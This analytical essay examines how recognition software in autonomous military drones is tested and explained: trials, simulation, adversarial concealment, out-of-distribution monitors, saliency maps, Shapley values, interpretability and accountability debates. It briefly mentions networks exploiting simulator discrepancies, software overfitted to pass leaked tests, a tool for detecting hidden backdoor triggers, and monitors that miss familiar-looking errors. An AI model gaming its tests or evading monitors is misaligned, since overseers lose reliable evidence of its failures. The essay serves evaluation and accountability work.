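Developers who lack enough trials can use synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than recorded by a camera. Deng explains that it appeals to armies because developers can render the same vehicle at any distance, from any angle and in any light, and the software can label each image automatically from the scene it rendered. Real footage covers a narrower range of views. A drone that flies high collects only pictures from high up, which may be of little use to one that flies low.

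Artificial pictures also help testers find particular faults, because testers can change one condition and keep the rest constant. Deng gives the example of a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which a recogniser did worst when the camera was directly above a person, building or tank, and improved as the camera moved to the side. The researchers thought this was probably because it had learned from pictures taken at ground level, which look more like views from the side. They could therefore recommend retraining it with more pictures from steep angles.

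Synthetic trials are much worse at proving that no faults remain. A simulator can run three million clean trials over a weekend, and 3/n then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in a million, but only for the simulated world. Deng calls this world's difference from the real one the "reality gap", and notes that sophisticated networks often learn to exploit small discrepancies. If every simulated tank has slightly sharper edges than its background, a network can learn to find sharp edges, and it will keep finding them in every simulated test. Artificial images can also amplify bias in the real images developers derived them from, so an army would learn little about the last section's region B from a simulator modelled on region A. The practical answer is to use simulation to choose which conditions to test in the few live trials, and to distrust any simulated result that live trials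 in the same conditions do not match.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The 3/n bound is valid only if the objects a drone meets are a random sample, and an enemy who wants the drone to fail will not present them at random. Suppose the drone fails in only 1% of the conditions it could meet. If the enemy finds out which conditions those are and can recreate them, the drone may fail nearly every time, even though the trials accurately measured how often it fails when nobody is trying to make it fail.

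Soldiers have long used concealment and decoys to deceive human observers, but a network relies on different cues than a person does, so a change that would fool one may not fool the other. Popular Science mentions an experiment in which a recogniser mistook an apple for an iPod because it had a paper label with the word "iPod" on it. The plastic sheets around Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks were an attempt at something similar.

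Deceiving a drone may harm civilians who had no part in the deception. If soldiers make their vehicles hard to recognise, the obvious response is to lower the drone's threshold or retrain it on disguised vehicles, and either change may lead it to flag more civilian ones. Fighters who hide among ordinary traffic create the same pressure to change the drone. Tests that measured wrongful flags before such a change would no longer apply after it. Testers can hire a team to play the enemy and look for weaknesses, which is far better than random trials alone, but the team can report only the weaknesses it finds.

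### Faults between the parts

A drone's camera, detector, tracker and flight software can each pass separate tests, and the drone as a whole can still do something nobody intended. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions within a system, and between it and other systems, that create feedback loops. They think these may be more likely in systems that use machine learning.

A group of drones can have faults that no trial of a single drone could reveal. Suppose each drone flags a vehicle as armoured if it scores at least 0.9, but lowers that threshold to 0.7 when another drone reports an armoured vehicle nearby, which seems a sensible use of shared information. One drone scores a tractor at 0.91 and reports it. A second drone, which had scored the same tractor at 0.75, now flags it too, and anyone watching sees two drones in agreement. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could affect each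 other in this way, and a hundred form 4,950. Testers who fly a hundred drones together have also run only one trial of the group.

Autonomous boats have had an accident of roughly this kind, though the record is incomplete. In June 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated past its support boat and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone boat's engine. The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command. An anonymous source in a Reuters report carried by Dawn blamed this accident and a later collision on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems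 and external autonomy software. Nothing published suggests that a learned system was at fault. The accident is evidence only that a command can do harm when it reaches a machine at the wrong moment, which a more accurate recogniser would not have prevented.

Errors can pass from machines to people in the same way. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the hypothetical example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports an area as almost free of civilians. The soldiers acting on the report would have no reason to doubt it and might have no time to check it. Testers who scored the drone on its own would record one wrong estimate but not the deaths that followed.

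### Making the war resemble the test

An army cannot test a drone in every condition of war, but it can use the drone only in conditions close to those it has tested. Limits on area and time help keep the drone within those conditions and give it fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose trials indicate that a drone wrongly flags at most 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets. If it searches a small area for ten minutes and meets 20 of them, the chance that it flags at least one is at most about 18%. If it roams a district all day and meets 2,000, it could wrongly flag up to 20 on average.

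Deng gives the example of the Guardium, an uncrewed Israeli ground vehicle that operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, a well-mapped place where little changed. In 2021, Spazian and colleagues considered such constrained autonomy feasible and potentially lawful, but doubted that weapons that carried out every step of a mission by themselves were feasible, desirable or legal. The Russian and Ukrainian drones described earlier have since made the doubt about feasibility look weaker, but they haven't settled whether such weapons are desirable or legal.

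Even in a limited area, conditions can change during the flight. A road may fill with refugees, or snow may start to fall. Limits on the type of target, such as "only other drones" or "only tanks", have a similar weakness because they depend on the recogniser to identify the target. Holland Michel told Popular Science that if a weapon meant for machines attacks people because its data about a building are incomplete, "you're back to square one". A geographical boundary is more dependable because ordinary hand-written software can enforce it, though this still requires the drone's position to be accurate.

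A monitor is a second piece of software that can detect changes the user did not foresee. It compares what the drone sees with what the recogniser learned from, and can make the drone hold its fire if the two differ too much. Almansour and Tonguz tested two types of monitor on their aerial pictures. Those that judged one picture at a time took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds, on a graphics processor more powerful than many drones carry, but were not very accurate. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, they rated the unfamiliar one as stranger between 71% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When set to sort 95% of one group (familiar or unfamiliar) correctly, each missorted at least 83% of the other, so a drone with such a monitor would hold its fire either almost everywhere or hardly ever.

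Monitors that compared a batch of 16, 32 or 64 pictures with the training data generally did much better, and one was reliable even with 16. But a batch monitor can only show that a region is unfamiliar, and can't pick out a particular unfamiliar tractor. In addition, 64 consecutive frames of a drone's video cover only about two seconds and are nearly identical, so they carry far less information than the 64 separate pictures in the study. Batch monitors therefore seem better suited to deciding whether to start an attack run over a new region than to stopping one in its last seconds. Neither type of monitor can catch a mistake about something that looks familiar, and a tractor that closely resembles an armoured vehicle may look very familiar.

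Trials of a recogniser apply only to the version tested. Retraining can shift every parameter, so engineers cannot assume that a fix for snow leaves the recogniser's performance on sand unchanged. An army that updated its drones every month and wanted to keep the 1% bound would need 3,600 failure-free trials a year. Testers can do much of this quickly by replaying recorded footage through the new version overnight. They have to keep some of the footage from the developers, though, because developers who see the test pictures, even only as a list of failures to fix, will eventually train the software to pass that particular test.

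Testers could also give commanders a more useful document than a single success rate. It would list the number of trials and mistakes in each season, region and kind of terrain, along with the conditions nobody tested. A commander about to send the drone over snow could then see whether it had been tested there. The record would also help the lawyers who review new weapons, but it could not show how the drone would behave in untested conditions.

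### Judging soldiers by their conduct

Defenders of weapons that use machine learning can reply that armies cannot read soldiers' brains either. An instructor passes a recruit based on what he does on the range and in exercises, without knowing how his neurons recognise a tank. If observing conduct is enough to approve a soldier, requiring people to understand a drone's mechanism looks like a double standard.

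The reply works against anyone who thinks an unreadable mechanism is enough to rule out a weapon, but it is a much weaker defence of short tests. A recruit who picks out the tanks in ten photographs taken in a desert has, by the formula above, shown only that his error rate is probably below 26%. Nobody worries about this, because instructors know from long experience that people who can recognise a tank on sand can recognise one on snow, and don't mistake a tractor for a tank when the light changes. The mine detectors that did worse in America than in Italy show that testers cannot assume the same of a learned recogniser.

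Dogs that search for explosives are a closer comparison. Nobody can read a dog's brain or ask it for its reasons, and armies trust dogs based on trials. But a search dog has one narrow task, its handler stays nearby and watches for signs that something is wrong, and a person decides what to do when it finds something. The comparison supports using opaque systems under tight limits with someone at hand, but not sending a drone 14 km away without a radio link.

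Soldiers can also notice that a situation is strange, and stop or ask. They do this imperfectly, and frightened or tired soldiers may not do it at all, but the quick monitors in Almansour and Tonguz's study are a poor substitute. A soldier's conduct also continues to be judged in the field, where comrades see it. A drone that transmits nothing and destroys itself on impact leaves no such record unless somebody recovers the wreckage.

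Software is easier to judge than people in one respect, because every copy of a recogniser is the same. The results of 30,000 trials of one copy apply to all of them, whereas an army would have to examine each of a thousand soldiers. This removes the best excuse for testing a drone as briefly as a recruit. A long test also costs little per drone when it covers thousands of them.

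## Can explanation methods show why a drone acted?

Trials can show how often a drone mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, but not why it gave one particular tractor a score of 0.91 and attacked it. Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to make such outputs understandable to people. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large XAI programme. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* gives its aim as creating AI systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. Appropriate trust can mean less trust, for instance if an explanation shows that a system recognises tanks by the sand under them.

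"Why" can mean which part of the image raised the model's score, how much each part contributed, what would have changed the result, or what happened inside the network. Different methods address these questions, and an army that buys a method for one can easily believe it also answers another. Some researchers would rather build a model that people can understand without a separate explanation method.

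### Heat maps over the picture

A heat map colours a picture according to how strongly each part affects the class score S. The simplest kind applies the arithmetic of training to the picture instead of the parameters. The computer works out how a slight change in each pixel x would change S (∂S/∂x), then gives the pixels with the largest effect the brightest colours. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does this for a late layer of the network instead of the pixels, which produces broad patches of colour.

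If the map highlights the arms of a front loader on the tractor, it shows that the network is sensitive to that area, but not what it responds to there. This could be the long thin shape, the shadow underneath or a shade of green, so the map can't confirm an engineer's suspicion that the network mistook the arms for a gun. The map also doesn't show what the score would be without the loader, because the calculation only covers slight changes.

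A heat map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing trained networks' parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and making a new map at each stage. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal as that learning disappears. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even after every layer had been randomized.

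Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero, and that only two fully passed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failures to an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without any training. A neat outline of a tractor therefore doesn't show that the network was responding to the tractor, because an edge detector would draw the same outline.

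The test is now a standard first check. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing it as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing is not enough, because a map can depend on the network and still mislead. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports that the test's results depend on the data, so researchers cannot rely on it alone to compare methods.

Researchers therefore also use deletion tests, in which they cover the parts of a picture that a map highlights and see whether the score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews this work and finds problems with these tests too. In one benchmark, several methods ranked the parts of a picture little better than chance. The results also depend on the size of the covered pieces and on what replaces them. If an engineer puts a grey square over the loader, the score may fall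 because the network was not trained on pictures of tractors with grey squares on them.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which concerns software for spotting AI-generated pictures, sets a stricter rule. A heat map counts as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights changes the software's score more than deleting what the best of three trivial maps highlights. The trivial maps are random noise, a blob in the centre and the picture's edges. The rule would also be a good one for heat maps sold to armies, because a drone on its final approach usually has its target in the middle of the picture, where even a central blob would look like a good explanation.

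Developers also use heat maps on networks that fly drones. *CMRL* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to a policy that uses depth images to steer around obstacles. The maps highlighted small and distant obstacles more strongly for this policy than for an older one, which fits the newer policy's better flying. The paper presents this as a qualitative comparison, which is weaker evidence than a deletion test.

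### Dividing the score into shares

Shapley values put numbers on the contributions. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a drone, the "members" are features of the picture and the "winnings" are the score. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The last bracket is the change in score when feature i is added to S. The formula takes a weighted sum of these changes over every possible S. The weights make the sum equal to the average change from adding i across all possible orders of adding the features.

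Take a picture with two features, the outline of the vehicle and the background:

| Features present | Score for "armoured vehicle" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Outline alone | 0.5 |
| Background alone | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the outline arrives first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5. If it arrives second, it raises it from 0.3 to 0.9. Its share is the average of the two increases:

outline = ½ (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

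background = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between the full score of 0.9 and the starting score of 0.1. They always add up to the whole difference, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

The shares do not show whether the features work together. In this example, the outline alone adds 0.4 and the background alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it evenly. Another drone might score 0.1 with neither feature, 0.6 with the outline alone, 0.4 with the background alone and 0.9 with both. Its outline always adds 0.5 and its background always adds 0.3, so it gets the same shares, and therefore the same explanation, as the first drone. But if both drones had a threshold of 0.55 and met the outline without the background, the first would hold its fire at 0.5 and the second would attack at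 0.6.

The shares can also depend on how an engineer removes the background, because painting it grey, blurring it or pasting in a different field can give different scores. Having many features also makes the calculation harder. Two features have four combinations, but 20 regions of a picture have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations.

Even perfect shares would not show whether the attack was justified. They divide up the network's score even if that score is wrong, so the outline could get 0.5 and the background 0.3 whether the object was a tank or a tractor. They also leave out facts that matter legally, such as who was standing nearby and what the attacker stood to gain.

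In *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation*, Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025) separately trained four networks to fly a simulated drone through tunnels. The networks used only the apparent motion of the surroundings across the camera's view, which honeybees also use. The researchers then estimated Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs, and found that the near edges of obstacles got the largest shares in all four networks. They think this could help engineers write a simple steering rule that people could read.

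That would be a good use of an explanation, but the result needs one more check. A method that merely traced edges would also produce large shares at edges. The agreement between the four networks does not rule this out, because the researchers applied the same method to the same recorded flights each time. Repeating the analysis on a network with random parameters would help settle the question, but the paper does not report such a test.

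*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes research on drone path planners that show operators which parts of the surroundings influenced a manoeuvre, so that they can check whether the drone is responding to obstacles or to a coincidental pattern in its training data.

### What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "the drone would have held its fire if the loader had been lowered". People who ask why something happened often want this kind of answer. It can also give a different impression of each feature's importance than the shares do. If the first drone in the example had a threshold of 0.7, removing either the outline or the background would have stopped the attack, although the outline has a share of 0.5 and the background only 0.3.

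Finding a counterfactual by changing the input and running the network again is harder than it sounds, as Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) explain in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, an account by one of the teams in DARPA's programme. People want to be told, for example, that a camera system would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothes. But the system's inputs are pixels, and careless changes to them can lead to misleading conclusions. The team therefore built a separate model of how meaningful factors, such as the number of enemies, influenced the network's actions.

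The team then had too many explanations to choose from, because many different changes can reverse one decision. They cited a philosophers' example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure seems worth mentioning. The team called ranking such explanations automatically an open research problem. In a weapon, the ranking is also a moral choice. "The drone would not have attacked a red tractor" may be true, but it suggests that the farmer's choice of paint caused the strike. "The drone would not have attacked at a threshold of 0.95" points to something the army could have changed.

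Sometimes no sensible counterfactual exists. Druce and colleagues trained a network to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The network seemed to play cleverly, turning into a side street just before an enemy reached it. But when they asked what it would have done without the enemy, the answers followed no pattern. They spent a long time looking for a bug in their explanation software before they suspected the network. Its score collapsed when they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, and had no general rule for engineers to find.

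If small changes to a scene produce erratic answers from a drone's network, engineers learn that it may not cope with new scenes, even if they never find out why. More varied training can help. In another game, two algorithms trained on 10,000 variants learned to handle 90% and 80% of new ones.

Researchers still treat counterfactual explanations as a future addition to learned controllers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti and Gigante, 2026) lists them among the planned improvements to a system that advises on aircraft speed and heading.

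### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. She recommends designing models that people can read from the start. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model of how the first behaves. If the two matched in every case, people could use the simpler one and wouldn't need the black box, and if they don't, the explanation is sometimes wrong.

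*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. DARPA started from the opposite assumption. A chart in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by its programme manager, Turek, ranks deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees lowest for performance and highest for explainability. The slides call the chart "notional", so it illustrates a belief rather than measured results.

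The programme's own results partly undermined the belief that explanation and accuracy conflict. One of its techniques compared the evidence behind a network's decision with the evidence the network had used in training, and corrected some mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft. But the technique improved an opaque network, so it does not support Rudin's stronger claim that a readable model could replace such a network.

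Rudin's case is easiest to make where the inputs already mean something to people, as a patient's age and blood pressure do. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, but Rudin also includes computer vision among her examples, and others have continued in that direction. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that maps how much each patch of an image contributed to its answer. These maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's parameters. With such a classifier, an engineer could learn how much the patch with the loader counted towards "armoured vehicle", but it would still be hard to tell what made that patch look military.

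For a weapon, the dispute about accuracy should be tested in practice. An army could have both kinds of recogniser built and compare them on the same aerial pictures. If the readable one did equally well, there would be little justification for using the opaque one. If the readable one made twice as many wrongful flags, using it would put more civilians at risk, though engineers might also find and fix its faults sooner.

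Readable models have progressed further in flying than in recognition, because a flight controller's inputs can include meaningful quantities such as speed and distance. One method, distillation, trains a decision tree to copy a network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* describes training the tree on the situations its own choices lead to, so that it learns to recover from its mistakes, and giving the most serious mistakes the most weight. *ReShap* (2026) combines distillation with Shapley values, and fits a tree and two kinds of simple equation to the choices a network makes in all the situations it encounters.

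If the tree then controls the drone, reading it shows how the drone actually makes decisions. Rudin's objection applies if the network stays in control and the tree only describes it. A tree that agrees with the network on 98% of decisions is wrong about one in 50, and a decision that ended in a crash is more likely than most to be one the tree gets wrong.

A compromise is to keep the network but have it compute intermediate quantities that people understand. The Delft racing drone's readable estimates of position and speed were a step in this direction, and *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) builds meaningful intermediate variables into a robot's navigation policy.

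### Tracing the computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how they produce its output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, compares this to reverse engineering. Researchers propose an account of how the network works, predict what a change to the network should do if the account is true, and then make the change to check. By this standard, heat maps and written rationales are useful clues but not explanations by themselves.

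Researchers often start with a network's activations, the values its parts pass on as they process a picture. A single activation usually means little, because the network spreads each concept over many activations and uses each activation for several concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They name an entry, such as "gun barrel", by looking at the pictures that activate it, then switch it off to see how the first network's output changes. Suppose that network gives a tractor with a loader a score of 0.91 for "armoured vehicle". If switching off the "gun barrel" entry lowers the score to 0.2, the researchers have evidence that the network mistook the loader for a gun, which a heat map could not have shown.

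The textbook lists several limits. Different dictionaries may fit the same activations equally well, one concept may be split across several entries, and people naming the entries may see what they expect. Switching an entry off can also put the network into a state that no real picture would produce, so its response may reveal little about normal operation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested whether three measures of faithfulness could tell good explanations from bad ones. It randomised concept-based explanations and checked whether each measure then gave them worse scores. Only the measure the paper proposes did so consistently.

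Most of this research concerns language models. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes its use in vision as still limited. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports progress with vision transformers, a common type of image network. The paper traces the connections a network uses to recognise a particular class, then steers the network's behaviour through them. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little earlier work on robots.

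*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied robot arms run by the kind of model that can also fly drones from instructions in words. One arm could put a tin of soup in a basket on command, but when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the arm put the soup on the floor.

To find out why, the researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while it was processing a different scene and instruction. One model repeated the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 trials, whatever its camera showed. In tests on a real arm, the researchers made the recording and then moved a block 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the hand closed where the block had been, on empty air or on another block. They conclude that the activations encode a movement to fixed coordinates rather than the idea of picking up a visible object.

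One objection is that inserting activations close to the output may amount to inserting the finished movement, which would make a replay unsurprising. But the accident with the basket supports their reading, because nobody had inserted anything there. The effect varied between models and dropped to 52.1% in one, so an engineer could not assume that a drone worked the same way.

Another of their results shows that a good fit can be misleading. They averaged one model's activations over the steps of a movement and rebuilt them from a dictionary. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation, but when the arm ran on it, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The missing few per cent included information needed to distinguish approaching an object from gripping it.

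The field is moving quickly but remains young. In October 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* could still claim to be the first systematic study of how changing an instruction's wording affects the computations inside such models. Today, an investigator who wanted a mechanistic account of a drone strike would have to treat it as a research project.

### What users learned in DARPA's studies

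According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme tested explanations on people as well as on networks. Turek reports that about 12,700 people took part, and that researchers supervised about 1,900 of them while the rest worked through the experiments by themselves.

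Turek found that participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. However, the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

In one of the studies, radiologists saw examples chosen to show how software diagnosed a collapsed lung. Afterwards, they could predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The examples had taught them about the software, as intended. Likewise, learning to predict what the recogniser will flag would not teach a drone operator which vehicles are military.

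Another project, described in *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021), studied drones that delivered supplies. Users of its system, COGLE, chose the better of two AI-controlled drones for missions in the mountains. COGLE explained in words what each drone did and why, and marked the risks on a map. Explanations given after the user's decision had only a small effect on how well people learned to pick the better drone by themselves. The team concluded that explanations before a decision would probably be more useful.

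Druce and colleagues got a better result with a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Players defended a base and could hand half of their troops to an AI. After studying its past decisions with explanations, they understood better when it would do well, and their scores improved. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game and expected this AI to behave like the ones they knew, so the researchers had to overcome what they call "impressively wrong mental models". An earlier version of the experiment failed because the game was too complicated to explain in the hour available.

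Both teams were testing their own software, and neither task involved killing anyone. Still, the contrast suggests that explanations work best as training, when the task is simple enough and people have time to go through replays. Armies prepare soldiers for new equipment under roughly these conditions, but conditions in the last ten seconds before a strike are very different.

### Before, during and after the flight

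Designers get the most from explanation methods. They have the network, the training pictures and months in which to run every method described here. An explanation doesn't have to be right to be useful to them, because they can check it. If a heat map suggests that the drone is responding to loaders, they can test the network on photographs of a hundred tractors with and without one. Turek describes a tool from the programme that helped people detect whether somebody had tampered with a network's training to give it a hidden trigger. As of September 2020, people with the tool did this better than automatic checks alone.

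An operator who has to approve an attack may have only a few seconds, and no means of checking an explanation. A heat map that neatly outlines a vehicle could make automation bias worse, since it seems to confirm the score of 0.91 but comes from the same network. Druce and colleagues thought that their game-playing AIs were too complex to explain in real time, and offered reviews after the action instead. If a drone selects its own targets and has no radio link, nobody can read an explanation during the attack anyway. Its user can benefit only from what the designers explain before launch, such as that the drone tends to confuse loaders with guns. (Whether users are owed such an explanation is a moral question, which the next section takes up.)

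Investigators have more time than operators, but they have less material than designers because they depend on what the drone recorded. They may not need to look inside the network. *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) describes a test drone that hit an obstacle. The researchers traced the crash to the angle of approach, from which none of the drone's three sensors could detect the obstacle. When a change made the drone turn more sharply beforehand, the right-hand sensor partly detected the obstacle and the drone avoided it. A heat map would not have revealed this cause, because the obstacle never appeared in the network's inputs.

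### What a drone could record

Investigators can produce explanations after the flight, on a bigger computer than the drone carries. If the drone saves the network's exact inputs, an investigator with the same version of the software can run the network again and apply any explanation method to it. An exact Shapley calculation for 20 regions of one picture would take nearly ten hours at 30 runs a second, which is too slow for use in flight but manageable in an investigation.

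The storage needed is modest. The table assumes a flight of 15 minutes, 30 uncompressed colour pictures a second and 640 by 640 pixels in each:

| Record | Approximate size | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, object classes, threshold, permitted area, time limit | A few kilobytes | Which settings people chose |
| Boxes, classes and scores for 20 objects in every picture | 15 megabytes | Which object the drone attacked and what else it detected |
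| Pictures from the last ten seconds | 370 megabytes | What the network received before the attack, and by running it again, what raised the score |
| All pictures | 33 gigabytes | What the drone flew over without detecting |

All of this would fit on an ordinary memory card. Compressing the pictures would make them much smaller, but it changes pixels slightly, which could shift the score. If the policy adapts during the flight, the last ten seconds might not be enough.

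Drones that write out their reasons could log them using almost no storage. *FreeFly-Thinking* (2026) presents a navigation model that produces a written rationale, a point to fly to and a control action at each step. Its training rewards rationales that agree with the flight path. A rationale can agree with the path without being the real reason for it, so an investigator should treat it only as a lead to check against the pictures.

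Hernandez, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box*, warn that it is very hard to govern drones by understanding their internal mechanics. Saving a drone's inputs avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to understand the network on the day of the strike, and better methods may be developed later.

Recovering the record is the harder problem. A drone that returns to base brings back its memory card, but a one-way attack drone will probably destroy its card when it explodes. A crash-resistant casing like those used for airliner recorders would add weight and cost to a drone made of plywood and foam, and might still not survive the warhead. The drone could send the most important data by radio before impact, but not if the signal is jammed or the drone is operating without transmitting. The record is therefore most likely to be lost when no operator was watching.

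An army knows the information in the first row of the table before launch, so it could at least keep a copy on the ground of the software version, the classes, the threshold and the permitted area. After a strike on a tractor, investigators could run the same software version on hundreds of pictures of similar tractors. If it scored most of them above the threshold, they would have found a probable cause without needing the wreckage. If it scored nearly all of them low, they would know that something unusual had happened that afternoon, but they wouldn't know what it was.

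The side that was attacked has the strongest reason to read a drone's memory card and usually ends up with the wreckage, but it may be unable to read even an intact card. Armies have good reason to encrypt a drone's memory so that the enemy cannot copy its software. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drones had not encrypted theirs. If they encrypt the next version, only the army that launched the drone will have the key, and outsiders will have to rely on that army's account of what the log contains.

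## Do the people who use such a drone need to understand it?

A record that investigators read after a strike comes too late to help the commander who launched the drone. Campaigners and philosophers disagree about what that commander, and anyone who supervises the drone in flight, should understand before a strike. Some hold that nobody should use a weapon without being able to say what will make it attack. Others think users need to know how a weapon behaves, and that understanding why is mostly the engineers' job.

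### The demand for explicability

The British disarmament group Article 36 takes the central idea of its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* from civilian law and policy. A technology is explicable if people can understand its inner workings well enough to answer for its use. Civilian lawmakers have demanded explicability of systems that process people's data automatically, and as part of the response to people harmed by such systems. The group wants a similar legal requirement for autonomous weapons, which would rule out some designs and give officials who review new weapons a question to ask about the rest.

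In the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) ask that the user of a weapon be able to describe, before switching it on, the external conditions that will make it use force. They do not expect soldiers to become programmers, and point out that they themselves can talk online without fully knowing how the software works. They compare their requirement to European data protection law, which in their reading gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of automated decisions about them.

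The user of a radar-homing weapon could meet this demand by listing the kinds of transmitter it attacks. The user of a drone that has learned to recognise targets might be able to say only that it attacks things that look like tanks, without knowing what the software counts as looking like a tank. Moyes, the group's managing director, does not accept this as a meaningful explanation, and suggests that such software might be an unacceptable basis for a target profile. He objects more firmly to weapons that change their own target profile after launch, because nobody could describe the new profile in advance.

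A landmine would easily pass the same test, since anyone can explain that it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. So being explainable is not enough to make a weapon acceptable. The group also wants limits on the time and area of use and a ban on weapons that target people.

One reason to think explicability is necessary is that a user who does not know why a system works cannot tell when it will stop working. If the desert drone from the first section relies on the contrast between tank and sand, a night of rain could make it fail, because wet sand is darker. Every flight differs from the trials in countless ways, nearly all of them harmless. The trial record does not show which differences matter, but a user with some idea of why the drone works could tell.

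A second reason is that officers have to justify what they do. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, imagines a soldier whose targeting system reports with high confidence that a building contains enemy fighters, but gives no reason. He argues that commanders must justify their decisions to their superiors, the public and history, and that they cannot do so if nobody can explain the software's conclusion. Minor and colleagues add that an army could appoint someone to take the blame for a weapon that person does not understand, which they find hard to accept morally.

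Good test results can also justify using such a drone, though. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, because trials show that it helps, and few patients would call this irresponsible. But doctors also check the patient's blood regularly and can stop the treatment. A commander who relies on trials alone needs comparable safeguards, or a battlefield very much like the one in the trials.

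### Wood's reply

The philosopher Nathan Wood, in the 2024 paper that assumes armies will choose cautious thresholds, thinks people overrate the value of explainable AI for soldiers in the field, though he does not oppose the technology.

Wood notes that most autonomous weapons now in use contain little or no AI. Close-in guns that shoot down missiles, for example, identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Users need to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't, and good training can teach them this without giving them an engineer's knowledge. Other weapons contain AI that is simple enough to understand. Even opaque AI may be harmless if mistakes about targets are unlikely in the job it does. Wood's example is software that beat human pilots in simulated dogfights.

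This is a good answer to anyone who demands explanation software in every autonomous weapon. It has become less relevant to drones since 2024, because cheap ones now carry trained recognition software and fly towards petrol stations. The dogfight example also depends on which other aircraft are in the sky, since air defence crews have mistakenly shot down friendly jets and an airliner.

Wood also argues that explanations mainly help designers and the people who repair faults. He adds that explanations produced before an unsupervised flight would be of little use, because no one knows from which angle, in what light or at what temperature the weapon will encounter each object. An explanation that covered all these possibilities would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out factors that might matter.

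That is true of explanations of single decisions, but not of the general warnings that designers can give a commander before launch, for example that the drone confuses front loaders with guns. Wood is probably right that engineers will run the explanation methods, but that does not mean only engineers benefit from the results.

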